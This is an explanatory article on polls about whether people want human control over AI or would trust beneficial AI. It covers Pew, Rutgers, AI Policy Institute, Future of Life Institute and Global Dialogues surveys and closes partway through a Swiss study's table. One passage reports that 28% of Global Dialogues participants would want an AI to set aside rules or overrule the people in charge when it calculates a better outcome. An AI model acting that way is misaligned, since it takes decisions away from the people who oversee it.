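# Public opinion polls on keeping human control over AI versus trusting beneficial AI

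## What polls ask about human control, and what Pew and similar American surveys find

Pollsters often ask how much authority people want to keep over artificial intelligence (AI), including whether they would like more say over it in their own lives, which decisions they would let it make, and whether government should hold back its development. Americans' answers lean heavily toward human control, which means that people keep the authority and the practical ability to make decisions and to override or shut down an AI system. Some questions are about a person's control over the AI in their own life, while others, such as those on off-switches and superintelligence, are about humanity's control over AI as a whole.

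The majorities are harder to interpret. Suppose two patients both want a doctor to approve whatever an AI recommends. One expects the AI to make mistakes that a doctor would catch, and would happily drop the doctor if the AI turned out to do better alone. For this patient, control has instrumental value, meaning that it is worth having because it should lead to better or safer results. The other patient wants the doctor to decide even if that means some wrong diagnoses. This patient sees intrinsic value in control and wants it for its own sake. Both will tell a pollster that they want human control. They would disagree only about beneficial AI, which is AI that would produce good results for people whether or not people control it. The underlying question is whether people would still want humans to decide if an AI would decide well.

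### What a poll question can separate

Most poll questions about control don't mention a result. The Pew Research Center (2025), a nonpartisan American research organization, asked people to choose between being comfortable with the control they have and the statement "I'd like more control over how AI is used in my life." Both patients could pick that statement for different reasons.

Other questions involve a tradeoff. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall's report on a Gallup survey, found that 80% of U.S. adults favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed the development of AI capabilities. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. People will evidently give up speed for safety, but safety is itself a result, so a respondent who cares only about results can choose the rules without inner conflict.

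Pollsters need a stipulated-performance question to tell the two patients apart. Such a question has respondents assume that the AI decides better than a human, then asks who should decide. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults, asked a similar question: if it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human, would people rely solely on the AI, solely on the human, or on both? Of the respondents, 81% chose both, 14% the human alone, and 3% the AI alone.

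The 14% who turned down the better reader altogether seem to value control for itself, though some of them may not have believed the premise. In the same poll, 76% thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. The 81% are difficult to interpret because two readers may catch more than one, and relying on both leaves open who has the final say, meaning the power to make the binding decision after any advice. The question also doesn't measure how much accuracy anyone would sacrifice. The expected benefit a person gives up to keep a decision in human hands is the control premium, and measuring it takes a different kind of study.

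### Who answers, and how the wording steers them

Pew uses a probability sample, which means it selects people at random and nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. It mails invitations to random home addresses from a Postal Service list, and the people who agree join its American Trends Panel and take surveys regularly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 88% of the panel members invited to a June 2025 survey responded. The response rate falls to 3% when it also counts everyone who ignored the first letter, declined to join or dropped out later. Pew then weights the answers to match the population on age, education, party, religion, internet use and other characteristics.

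An opt-in panel draws on people who signed up to take online surveys, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. This method is cheaper, but people who volunteer for online surveys may differ from their neighbors in ways the weights miss, such as how comfortable they are with technology.

Question wording can distort results in any sample. People tend to agree with a statement when they aren't offered an opposing one, which is called acquiescence bias. In Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,800 registered voters for an advocacy group, 69% agreed that AI will eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and the question included no opposing statement. The format seems to have done little harm here, since 71% said fewer jobs when the Pew Research Center (2026) let people choose between more jobs, fewer jobs and not much difference.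 The risk is greater on less familiar topics. One remedy is a forced choice, which makes respondents pick between two opposed statements or policies, as Gallup's question did. Pew's control question also offers two opposed statements, in rotating order, but lets people say they aren't sure.

### Personal control in Pew's surveys

In that June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, 61% wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, up from 55% in August 2024. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% weren't sure. Asked separately how much control people have over whether AI plays a part in their lives at all, 57% answered "not too much" or "none." Still, 73% would let AI assist with their day-to-day tasks at least a little, though only 13% would accept a lot of help.

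Kennedy and colleagues also break the results down by group, which makes it hard to attribute the 61% to simple dislike of AI. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 69% want more control, compared with 51% of those with a high school education or less. Yet the postgraduates are also more willing to let AI help them, with 14% refusing any assistance, compared with 36% of the less educated group. Feeling a lack of control also doesn't always go with wanting more of it. Among people 65 and older, 74% say they have little or no control, compared with 42% of adults under 30, but 59% of each group want more.

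The question concerns people's control over AI in their own lives, not humanity's control over AI. It also doesn't specify who is using the AI, which will often be a company, an employer or a government office. The 61% would include both someone who wants to switch off the AI summaries in a search engine and someone who would never let a machine decide anything important. Distrust of companies and regulators could account for much of the majority. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which covers 5,119 adults, 59% had little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 67% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Because the control question doesn't mention outcomes, it can't show what people would choose if more control made things worse.

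There is some evidence that the wish for control doesn't simply follow from pessimism. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to the public and to 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% expected to benefit personally, compared with 24%. If people wanted control only because they expect AI to go badly, far fewer experts should want it, but the shares were similar, at 57% of experts and 55% of the public.

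This near-tie also has an instrumental explanation. Seven in ten experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and six in ten of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly. An expert who is hopeful about the technology but distrusts the companies deploying it would want more control without valuing it for its own sake. The experts were authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who chose to respond, and Pew did not weight their answers, so the results represent only those who responded.

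The Pew Research Center's longest-running measure is the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, which was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and has barely changed since, standing at 52% again in June 2026. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, so the first figure isn't strictly comparable, but the large increase came after December 2022. Between 2024 and 2025, concern fell from 51% to 50% while the share wanting more personal control rose six points. Two readings a year apart are thin evidence, but they suggest that the growing demand for control didn't come from a general rise in concern.

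One Pew question comes closer to delegation, which means letting an AI make a decision rather than advise the person who decides. Pew asked whether AI will ever reach a point where "you would trust it to make important decisions for you." In June 2025, 13% said it will, 54% said it won't and 33% weren't sure. Those who said no don't necessarily value human control for its own sake. Although the word "ever" invites people to imagine a much better AI than today's, they may have meant that AI will never be good enough, rather than that no amount of quality would be enough. In August 2024, the same 13% said yes, but 63% said no and 23% weren't sure. At least some of the earlier refusals were probably forecasts about the technology, because people have reason to revise a forecast within ten months but little reason to become unsure about an objection of principle.

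### Where people accept AI, and the reasons they give

Pew also asked how big a role AI should play in ten areas, putting five of them to each half of the sample. The Pew Research Center published these percentages:

| Area | Big role | Small role | No role | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35 | 39 | 12 | 14 |
| Searching for financial crimes | 35 | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 32 | 38 | 15 | 14 |
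| Developing new medicines | 31 | 35 | 18 | 16 |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23 | 38 | 22 | 17 |
| Providing mental health support | 11 | 34 | 36 | 18 |
| Selecting jurors | 5 | 28 | 47 | 19 |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 4 | 23 | 60 | 13 |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 3 | 16 | 66 | 15 |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3 | 8 | 73 | 16 |

A "role" can be anything from advice to full delegation, so the table doesn't rank how much authority people would give AI. The areas near the top involve searching through large amounts of data, which is consistent with people accepting AI where they think it's good at the job. The stakes don't seem to be decisive, since 61% would give AI a role in identifying criminal suspects, where a mistake can ruin a life.

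The results at the bottom of the table are harder to explain. A person might reject AI in governing the country because citizens ought to govern themselves. But an AI that predicts whether two people could fall in love takes no decision away from them, and two-thirds still want AI to play no role at all in matchmaking. Some of what looks like a demand for human control may be a feeling that machines don't belong in certain parts of life, regardless of who has the final say. Or people may just think AI would be very bad at matchmaking.

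Another set of Pew questions described something good, then revealed that AI was involved. If respondents learned that AI had created a song they really liked, 38% said they would like it less and 58% said their view wouldn't change. If a helpful customer service chat turned out to be with a chatbot, 41% would feel worse and 53% would feel the same. More respondents said their view would change for a campaign speech (71% would view the candidate less favorably) or a news article (56% would be less confident in what they had learned). If AI had recommended a promising medical treatment to the doctor, 45% would feel worse about what the doctor told them, 13% would feel better, and 41% would feel no different.

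The song is the clearest case because a song that someone enjoys can't turn out to be mistaken. Learning that AI wrote an article or suggested a treatment, by contrast, may be evidence about its quality, which the reader or patient can't check. The 38% therefore seem to care about something beyond the result they experience, but their concern is that a person made the song, not that anyone kept control. Nobody in the story lost control of anything, and the patient's doctor still had the final say over the treatment. These answers show that people care about more than the quality of a result. People may also value control for its own sake, but the answers don't show that they do.

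Pew also asked people to explain in their own words why they had rated AI's benefits or risks as high or low, asking half the sample about benefits and the other half about risks. Among those who rated the risks to society as high, the most common reason (27%) was that AI erodes human abilities and connections. Damage to accurate information was second (18%), and concerns about humanity's control over AI were third (17%). Pew's coders divided these concerns about control into "AI taking over" and "no control over AI." Since 57% of adults rated the risks as high, that 17% is roughly one adult in ten. Few people bring up human control unprompted as a main reason for worry, although many more might agree that it matters if a pollster raised it.

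Most of the reasons people gave concern consequences. A man in his sixties feared that society would be too slow to control AI and unable to soften the upheaval that followed, which is an instrumental reason for keeping control. A woman in her thirties came closer to an intrinsic reason when she wrote that meeting hardships and overcoming them is "essential to forming our character." Even a flawless AI would threaten that. But her worry is about effort and skill rather than control, since a society could keep full authority over its AI systems and still grow lazy.

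### The final say in medicine, hiring and parole

Pew's newest survey on the subject asks more directly who should have the final say. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 about eight healthcare tasks. For each task, people could accept AI on its own, accept it with a final human review, or want no AI at all. For translating between patients and staff, 26% would let AI work alone, 52% wanted human review and 12% wanted no AI. For decisions on insurance claims, 5% would let AI decide alone and 46% wanted no AI.

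In the same survey, 37% expected the use of AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment to improve patients' health, 36% expected it to make their health worse, and 26% expected little difference. Far more people expect AI to improve health than would let it decide an insurance claim. The comparison is loose because an insurer's AI serves the insurer's interests, and a patient can believe in AI diagnosis while expecting the insurer to use AI to find reasons not to pay.

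Differences between income groups favor an instrumental reading, in which people's openness to AI depends on the results they expect from it. Among upper-income adults, 55% expect better outcomes, compared with a quarter of lower-income adults, and upper-income adults are also more open to AI in all eight tasks. For prescription refills, the gap is 86% to 59%, counting both those who want human review and those who don't. However, what people count as a good outcome may go beyond health. In *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, an online article on the same survey, Pasquini (2026) notes that 47% think AI will worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% think it will improve it. A patient who wants a human doctor for the sake of that relationship still wants a result, even if measures of diagnostic accuracy wouldn't capture it.

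*53% of US adults feel they have no say* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that a majority told Pew they have not too much or no control over AI in their own healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. Telling patients would meet that demand without giving them or their doctors any more authority over the AI.

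The National AI Opinion Monitor, a tracking project led by Rutgers University researchers, asked about five consequential decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. The Rutgers report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final decision without human supervision in any of them. Between 45% and 54% would keep AI out completely, depending on the decision. The share who would let AI assist but not decide was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Yet 46% express confidence in AI to act in the public interest.

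If 46% of respondents are confident in AI and fewer than 10% would let it make the final decision on something like parole, then at least 36% must be confident in AI but still unwilling to give it that decision. We would expect this pattern if people valued human control for its own sake.

Instrumental reasons would also lead people to want a human to make the final call. Someone can be confident that AI will serve the public interest in general without believing that it judges parole cases better than a parole board. Someone can also expect an AI to do well on average and still want a human there for the rare disaster. A rejected applicant can argue with a loan officer, or complain to the officer's boss, and might get a mistake corrected. Some people would want a human to answer to them even if complaining never changed anything, which is closer to an intrinsic value, but the Rutgers figures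 can't separate these people from the rest. The human making the final call is an employer, a bank or a parole board, so respondents who insist on a human are choosing which authority to live under and gain no personal control.

The Monitor's 46% confidence figure is uncertain. It comes from an online survey of 5,154 adults, conducted through a market research firm between July 5 and August 1, 2026, with quotas and weights instead of random selection. It is also hard to reconcile with Pew's probability sample from February 2026, in which 16% expected AI's effect on society to be positive and 31% expected equal parts good and bad. The questions differ, so both results may be right, but they indicate quite different levels of trust.

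Party politics may also affect these answers. Between late 2024 and August 2026, Democrats' confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Over nearly the same period, in Pew's surveys, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. AI itself is unlikely to have become worse for one party and better for the other, so the confidence answers may partly reflect who is running the country. If they do, they are a poor measure of how well people expect an AI to decide a loan or a parole case. Support for strict regulation differs much less by party, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

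## The AI Policy Institute's and Future of Life Institute's polls on controlling advanced AI

Pew mostly asks about the AI in people's own lives. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which both campaign for tighter limits on AI, have polled Americans about humanity's control over AI. They ask about off-switches and about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Up to 86% of respondents favored human control in these polls, but both organizations had a stake in that result.

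### Who runs the polls

Daniel Colson founded the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, in 2023. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute said its core mission was to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future of AI." It added that the field lacked an organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion," and that it intended to use what Americans feel to pressure lawmakers. A pollster with such a mission may still be right about public opinion, but it also chooses the questions and which answers go in the headline.

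The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), it accused the leading AI companies of racing toward superhuman systems and called its own survey results "a clear mandate" for caution.

The AI Policy Institute answers doubts about its method with a test from 2023. It hired the polling company YouGov to ask the same target population a set of its questions, identically worded. The results "tracked closely across items," according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). This is some reassurance about the opt-in panels the institute uses, but not about its questions, because leading wording would influence YouGov's respondents too.

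Pew's surveys offer an outside check on the panels. In June 2026, 56% of the institute's respondents were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% of Pew's probability sample. The comparison is rough because the two questions have different middle options, but the panels don't seem to be the main problem.

### Slowing AI down: the 2023 polls

The AI Policy Institute's first polls are old now, but they show how much results can depend on the question. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the institute in July 2023. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 72% preferred slowing AI development. A year later, TIME reported the figure from the institute's polling as 82%.

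The AI Policy Institute's launch announcement compared the 72% of respondents who wanted to slow AI down with the 8% who wanted to speed it up. Both figures are real, but they come from different questions. *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls by the research group AI Impacts, gives the details. In one question, 72% wanted to "slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" and 12% wanted to go faster. In the other, which followed brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately", a wording few people would oppose, and 8% chose speeding up. Combining the two questions made support for speeding up look a third smaller than it was in the first question.

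A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research drew less support in the July poll, with 49% in favor and 25% against. YouGov had found 58% support that spring for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, so sponsorship by an advocacy group doesn't necessarily raise support. The answer options also matter a good deal. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) includes a Public First survey in which 39% chose to continue at around the same pace, 33% to slow down and 11% to accelerate. More recently, YouGov (2026) found a majority on a related question despite a middle option, with 65% saying AI is advancing too quickly and 22% saying the pace is about right.

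In September 2023, another YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, with 1,118 respondents, found that 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence. TIME later reported that 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans in the institute's polling wanted policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities. Someone could agree with that and still welcome superhuman AI that arrived slowly.

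### Agreeing with control when nobody argues against it

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels whether they agreed with three statements about human control over AI (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Of the respondents, 86% agreed that there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." On the second statement, 84% agreed that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" as they grow more powerful, and that Congress "should ensure this risk is addressed." On the third, 82% agreed that AI companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until the companies "can demonstrate they can control them."

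None of the three statements came with an opposing argument, which leaves them open to acquiescence bias. The item about Congress also combines two claims, so a voter who doubts that the risk is serious but sees no harm in Congress looking into it has to accept or reject both. If the questions followed the published order, respondents saw these statements shortly after six questions about safety reviews and standards, two of which mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

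The same survey did state a case on each side for several oversight proposals, and those drew less support:

| Proposal | Opposing case in the question | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off-switch | None | 86 | 6 | 9 |
| Congress should address loss of control | None | 84 | 7 | 10 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show control | None | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| Required safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71 | 13 | 16 |
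| Formal safety review | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Government safety testing | Government influence over companies, slower American AI | 59 | 23 | 18 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Foreign influence, China developing AI without limits | 55 | 26 | 19 |

The opposing arguments can't explain the whole difference, because the proposals differ too. Government testing of private companies' products would probably divide people more than an off-switch would, however the questions were worded.

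*AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters published by the Human Statement campaign, allows a cleaner comparison because it put much the same idea to the same people in two formats. When they rated a principle by itself, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and that humans should choose whether to delegate decisions to it, while only 4% disagreed. In a forced choice, 77% preferred a statement that begins "AI must stay under human control," 11% preferred one that begins "AI should run with more independence because speed and scale matter," and 12% weren't sure. Support for control was thus about six points lower when people saw an opposing case, and opposition was nearly three times as high, though still small. The forced choice came earlier in the questionnaire, so people had already read the counterargument when they rated the principle, which may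 have narrowed the gap. One-sided wording seems to have inflated support for control, but a large majority still chose control when offered the alternative.

The statement that 77% backed also covers more than control. It includes a demand that builders be honest about what their AI can do, which is popular in its own right. The principle that 83% accepted leaves the choice about delegation to humans, so someone who would gladly hand most decisions to a good AI could agree with it, provided that people chose to hand them over.

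### What the other side offers

The AI Policy Institute says it paired most of its policy options with their strongest objection, but it didn't do so in its most lopsided forced choice. In that question, 78% chose mandatory guardrails, including measures to stop AI from evading human control, and 8% chose no regulation. The no-regulation option, under which users would bear all legal responsibility for illegal activity, was worded without any argument in its favor, such as faster innovation.

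Changing the alternative offered can reverse a poll's result. 63% of the institute's respondents chose a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe, over no regulation, but 21% chose the same ban over guardrails. Most people who chose the ban over no regulation evidently wanted some protection, but not necessarily a ban.

When the polls include an argument for the alternative to control, it is usually about speed. In the Human Statement poll, the alternative says that oversight rules "slow progress and block useful systems" and offers "fast fixes when problems appear," which accepts that there will be problems. In the 2024 poll that TIME reported, the alternative to a careful approach was moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be first to get extremely powerful AI. An option in the June 2026 survey comes closest to promising good results,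 though it presents them only as a hope. It was to give developers freedom to innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public, and 17% chose it. The 71% who chose the other option preferred a form of control by one country, keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies.

None of these questions required respondents to turn down an AI known to be good for people. Choosing control meant giving up some speed, some innovation or an advantage over China. Most voters said they would make that tradeoff, but the polls don't show whether they would give up a better outcome to keep control.

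### "Until it can be controlled"

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 adults offered a firmer refusal, that nobody should ever build superhuman AI. In total, 64% either chose that or wanted companies to wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe and controllable. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, puts "never" at 30%, which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI after the proof. Bryson Gillette describes its respondents as randomly selected, but it reached them by text message and through a panel, and a random draw from people who signed up for surveys isn't a probability sample.

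The 34% could include both people who want control only as protection and people who want it for its own sake. Both groups would hold off until the AI is "safe and controllable" and would be satisfied once it was. They would disagree only about an AI that was safe but that nobody could control, and the poll doesn't test that case because the phrase combines the two conditions. The AI Policy Institute's 82% item has the same limitation, since a company that demonstrates control would satisfy both groups.

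The 30% who said "never" seem more likely to value control in itself, because no proof would persuade them. But they may also think that no proof could be trusted. The share saying "never" fell to 17% for "expert-level" AI, which the survey described as performing as well as skilled human experts. People who object to machines taking over decisions have reason to object to expert-level AI too, since its listed tasks included managing corporate strategy without human help. So part of the difference probably reflects how dangerous the more powerful AI sounds.

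The survey also asked people to rate six possible reasons not to build superhuman AI. In all, 65% thought the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason, and 66% thought human extinction was. All six reasons scored between 61% and 66%, and between 48% and 52% among people who knew least about AI's current abilities. The 65% could be a sign of attachment to control, since losing decisions to a machine isn't obviously a disaster the way extinction is, but such similar scores suggest that many respondents were reacting to a list of alarming things without weighing each one.

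*AI Principles* has a more relevant item. 72% agreed that AI development must not "irreversibly reduce our agency over our future," and 21% were unsure. This item is about protecting agency itself and doesn't mention safety. It had less support than a mechanism for shutting down powerful AI, which 83% supported. The agency item doesn't involve a trade-off, though, so it can't show how much people would give up to keep their agency.

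### Few people expect smarter AI to be good for them

Fear alone could explain most of these majorities. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that also measures which videos win support for Democrats, asked whether AI that became more intelligent than humans would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people. 17% said beneficial and 69% said harmful, according to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. This pessimism is specific to AI smarter than humans. In the same set of results, opinion on the future development of AI was almost evenly split, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

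The AI Policy Institute found that 82% want no smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control. The other 18% disagreed or weren't sure, and the 17% who expect such AI to do people good could all fall within that group. The totals therefore don't prove that anyone holds both views. Some people surely do, but the two firms polled different samples five months apart, so the overlap can't be measured directly. By contrast, the Rutgers figures on parole show that at least 36% trusted AI and still refused it the final decision.

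An older survey asked about control more directly. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute hosted a web questionnaire to accompany *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark's book about the future of AI. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents the answers of the first 14,866 people to take it. One question was "If superintelligence arrives, who should be in control?" This improves on the "until" wording because respondents had to assume that superintelligence had arrived and couldn't answer by asking for a delay. However, the question didn't stipulate that the AI would govern well, and the introduction to another question raised the worry that superintelligent machines might end up controlling us. The respondents also chose to take part, so they probably lean heavily toward people already interested in superintelligence, and the large sample doesn't correct for that.

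### Jobs worry voters more

It is easy to agree that AI needs an off-switch, so that agreement is weak evidence of how much loss of control bothers people day to day. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), a think tank article, reports that voters lean toward economic disruption when asked whether that or AI falling out of human control worries them more. AI Impacts had reached a similar view of the 2023 polls, in which losing control of AI was less prominent than misinformation, automation and surveillance. Pew's result was also similar, with roughly one adult in ten naming humanity's control over AI as a main reason for concern in response to an open-ended question.

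The economic worry is partly about control as well. The Foundation for American Innovation article argues that, for workers, economic change and the question of who is in charge go together. It describes focus groups in which young Americans feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers, and that they would lose control over their working lives to their bosses.

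## International surveys on letting AI make decisions

American polls mostly ask people to choose between control and speed. Some international surveys ask more directly what people would let an AI decide, and one had participants assume that the AI decides more accurately than humans. That survey is part of the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys run by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public views on AI for developers and governments.

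### How the Global Dialogues work

In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries complete an online session of around half an hour. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), written for Prolific, describes the method. Prolific recruits the participants from its opt-in panel and sets quotas by world region, so if 8.5% of the world's population lives in Southeast Asia, 8.5% of the sample should come from there. Where participants are hard to find, anyone in the region can join on a first-come basis, so one or two countries can fill much of the quota.

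Participants choose between fixed answers and write their own reasons in one of seven languages. Software translates these reasons, and other participants vote on them. Unlike an ordinary poll, this method can show which arguments people from different groups agree with.

The sample is a weak guide to world opinion. In the ninth round, 67% of participants were under 35, and the group leaned toward city dwellers and people who spend a lot of time online. The project cautions that its survey isn't a nationally representative poll. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026) compared the first seven rounds with the world's population and found that the balance of men and women matched almost perfectly, but the combined mix of country, gender and age was far off. Once the answers are weighted to correct that mix, an average round is only about as precise as a random sample of 189 people,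 which implies a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points.

In the early rounds, 71% of participants said AI had already made their lives better. They are probably friendlier to AI than most people, and weighting can't correct for that. Their refusals to let AI make decisions are therefore stronger evidence of public opinion than their enthusiasm for AI.

### Trusting chatbots more than politicians

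The project's best-known finding comes from its 2025 index report, the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which states that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Participants seem to have rated the two separately rather than ranked them. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, 58% in the fourth round trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. The share who trust a chatbot more than a politician could be higher or lower than 58%, because people who trust both, or neither, may still trust one more.

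The trust figure also varies between the project's own accounts. Agnew, its research director, gives 56.6%, while the Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives 50%.

Another post, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, attaches the 58% to a different claim, that AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than local elected representatives. This is almost certainly a mix-up, because the 2025 index report puts agreement with nearly the same claim at 37%, and other rounds produced almost identical figures. The same organization's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* says the public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, but only a minority said so in each round. The mix-up matters because people who trust a chatbot won't necessarily want AI to make decisions for them. Most chatbots give advice and leave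 the final decision to the user.

Even the 37% may think poorly of politicians rather than highly of AI. Participants trusted family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots, and only about 34% trusted the companies that build AI.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* also reports that 28% would want an AI to set aside existing rules, or overrule the people in charge, when it calculates that doing so would turn out better. They would apparently give up some human control over AI for better results. The others don't necessarily value control for its own sake, since an AI could be wrong about which outcome is better, and overriding the rules is more drastic than deciding a case within them.

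People were more protective of control over their own affairs. In the sixth round, about eight in ten preferred an AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes matters, such as handling money or suggesting medical actions, even if that made it slower. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 94% of people who use AI daily at work want a person to step in when it makes an error, which is an instrumental reason to keep humans involved.

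### Who should decide when the AI is more accurate

The ninth round asked 1,103 participants in 69 countries to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Some participants may not have believed the premise. Still, "never" is a strong answer from a group that mostly likes AI, which makes it harder to argue that people want human control only because they think humans decide better.

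However, accuracy is only part of what makes a decision good. When Quinnipiac asked Americans about an AI proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 14% wanted to rely on the human alone. A scan either shows a tumor or doesn't, but no comparable fact makes a ten-year prison sentence correct. A judge has to weigh punishment against mercy and public safety, and lawmakers have to settle disputes between people who want different things. Someone could accept that an AI more accurately predicts who will reoffend and still expect it to hand out worse sentences.

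The same round also asked how people would most like their community to handle decisions. The project reports that 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they make the decision themselves, 8.4% chose a human deciding on their behalf, and 3.7% chose an AI deciding on their behalf. If people objected mainly to AI, far more of them should have picked the human, so much of the resistance seems to be to letting anyone else decide for them.

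Among the 12% who would let someone else decide, about seven in ten still chose a person over an AI. But the gap between the two choices is less than five percentage points of the whole sample, which is too small to be sure that people preferred a human.

When it came to help, participants preferred AI. For decisions about spending local taxes or resources, 47.8% wanted assistance from AI and 28.0% from a human. AI also led for local services, everyday administration and rules for online content. Support fell sharply as the AI's role moved from helping people take part to taking their place:

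| Role for AI in community decisions | Share in favor (%) |
|---|---|
| Sending a personal report on how a decision affects their household (would make them more likely to take part) | 77.2 |
| Helping them understand the issues while they decide | 49.7 |
| Finding common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0 |
| Applying existing rules quickly, instead of a longer in-person meeting | 33.0 |
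| Representing their arguments | 26.6 |
| Finding common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5 |
| Attending a meeting in their place | 9.5 |
| Deciding on their behalf | 3.7 |

These figures come from differently worded questions, so small differences between rows mean little. However, when the question mentioned a longer meeting, 33.0% of participants preferred the AI, about nine times the share who wanted an AI to decide for them. Saying in a survey that you want to decide for yourself takes little effort, while actually doing so can take a whole evening. Participants may also have found this use of AI easier to accept because the AI would only apply existing rules.

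Participants' opinion of AI's judgment doesn't explain why only 3.7% chose to have an AI decide, either. In this round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives, so at least about 33% of the sample held that view but didn't choose to have an AI decide. The Rutgers survey found a similar gap among Americans, many of whom were confident in AI but wouldn't give it the final decision on parole. In both cases, people may not have expected worse decisions as a result of keeping humans in charge. A participant can rank AI above politicians and still expect the best decisions to come from citizens advised by an AI.

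Some participants may also want to decide because they expect others to neglect them. When asked what stops them from having a say in community decisions, 48.7% said a main reason was that their view wouldn't change anything. For people who feel ignored, a bigger say is valuable as a means to better treatment.

One of the most widely endorsed reasons for refusing AI was that "we humans are the ones affected", so humans should make the decision rather than an AI that isn't affected at all. At least 45% of every demographic group the project measured agreed. This reason comes closer to valuing human control for its own sake, because it doesn't depend on how well the AI decides.

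The idea that the people affected by a decision should make it can also have a practical basis, because they have more reason to be careful. Taken literally, though, the idea is too broad, since it would have defendants rather than judges decide their sentences. Participants probably meant that humans as a group should govern human affairs, even when one person has power over another. That would be a wish for humanity to control AI, whereas the preference for deciding community matters themselves is about each person's own share of power. The project's results include both preferences, and a person could easily hold one without the other.

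### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

A Swiss study shows that the amount of control people want over AI can change quickly. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 adults in January and February 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a separate group of 1,488 in July and August 2023, after the launch. A polling company set quotas for age, gender and language region, then weighted the answers to match the Swiss population on those characteristics as well as education and political orientation.

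The study covered seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting insurance premiums, approving loans, diagnosing patients, choosing job applicants to interview, ending a medical therapy and releasing prisoners. For each one, respondents chose the best way to make it from four levels of human control. Averaged over the seven decisions, the answers were:

| Best way to make the decision | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) |
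|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 8 | 7 |
| AI decides, and a human checks and intervenes if necessary | 30 | 26 |
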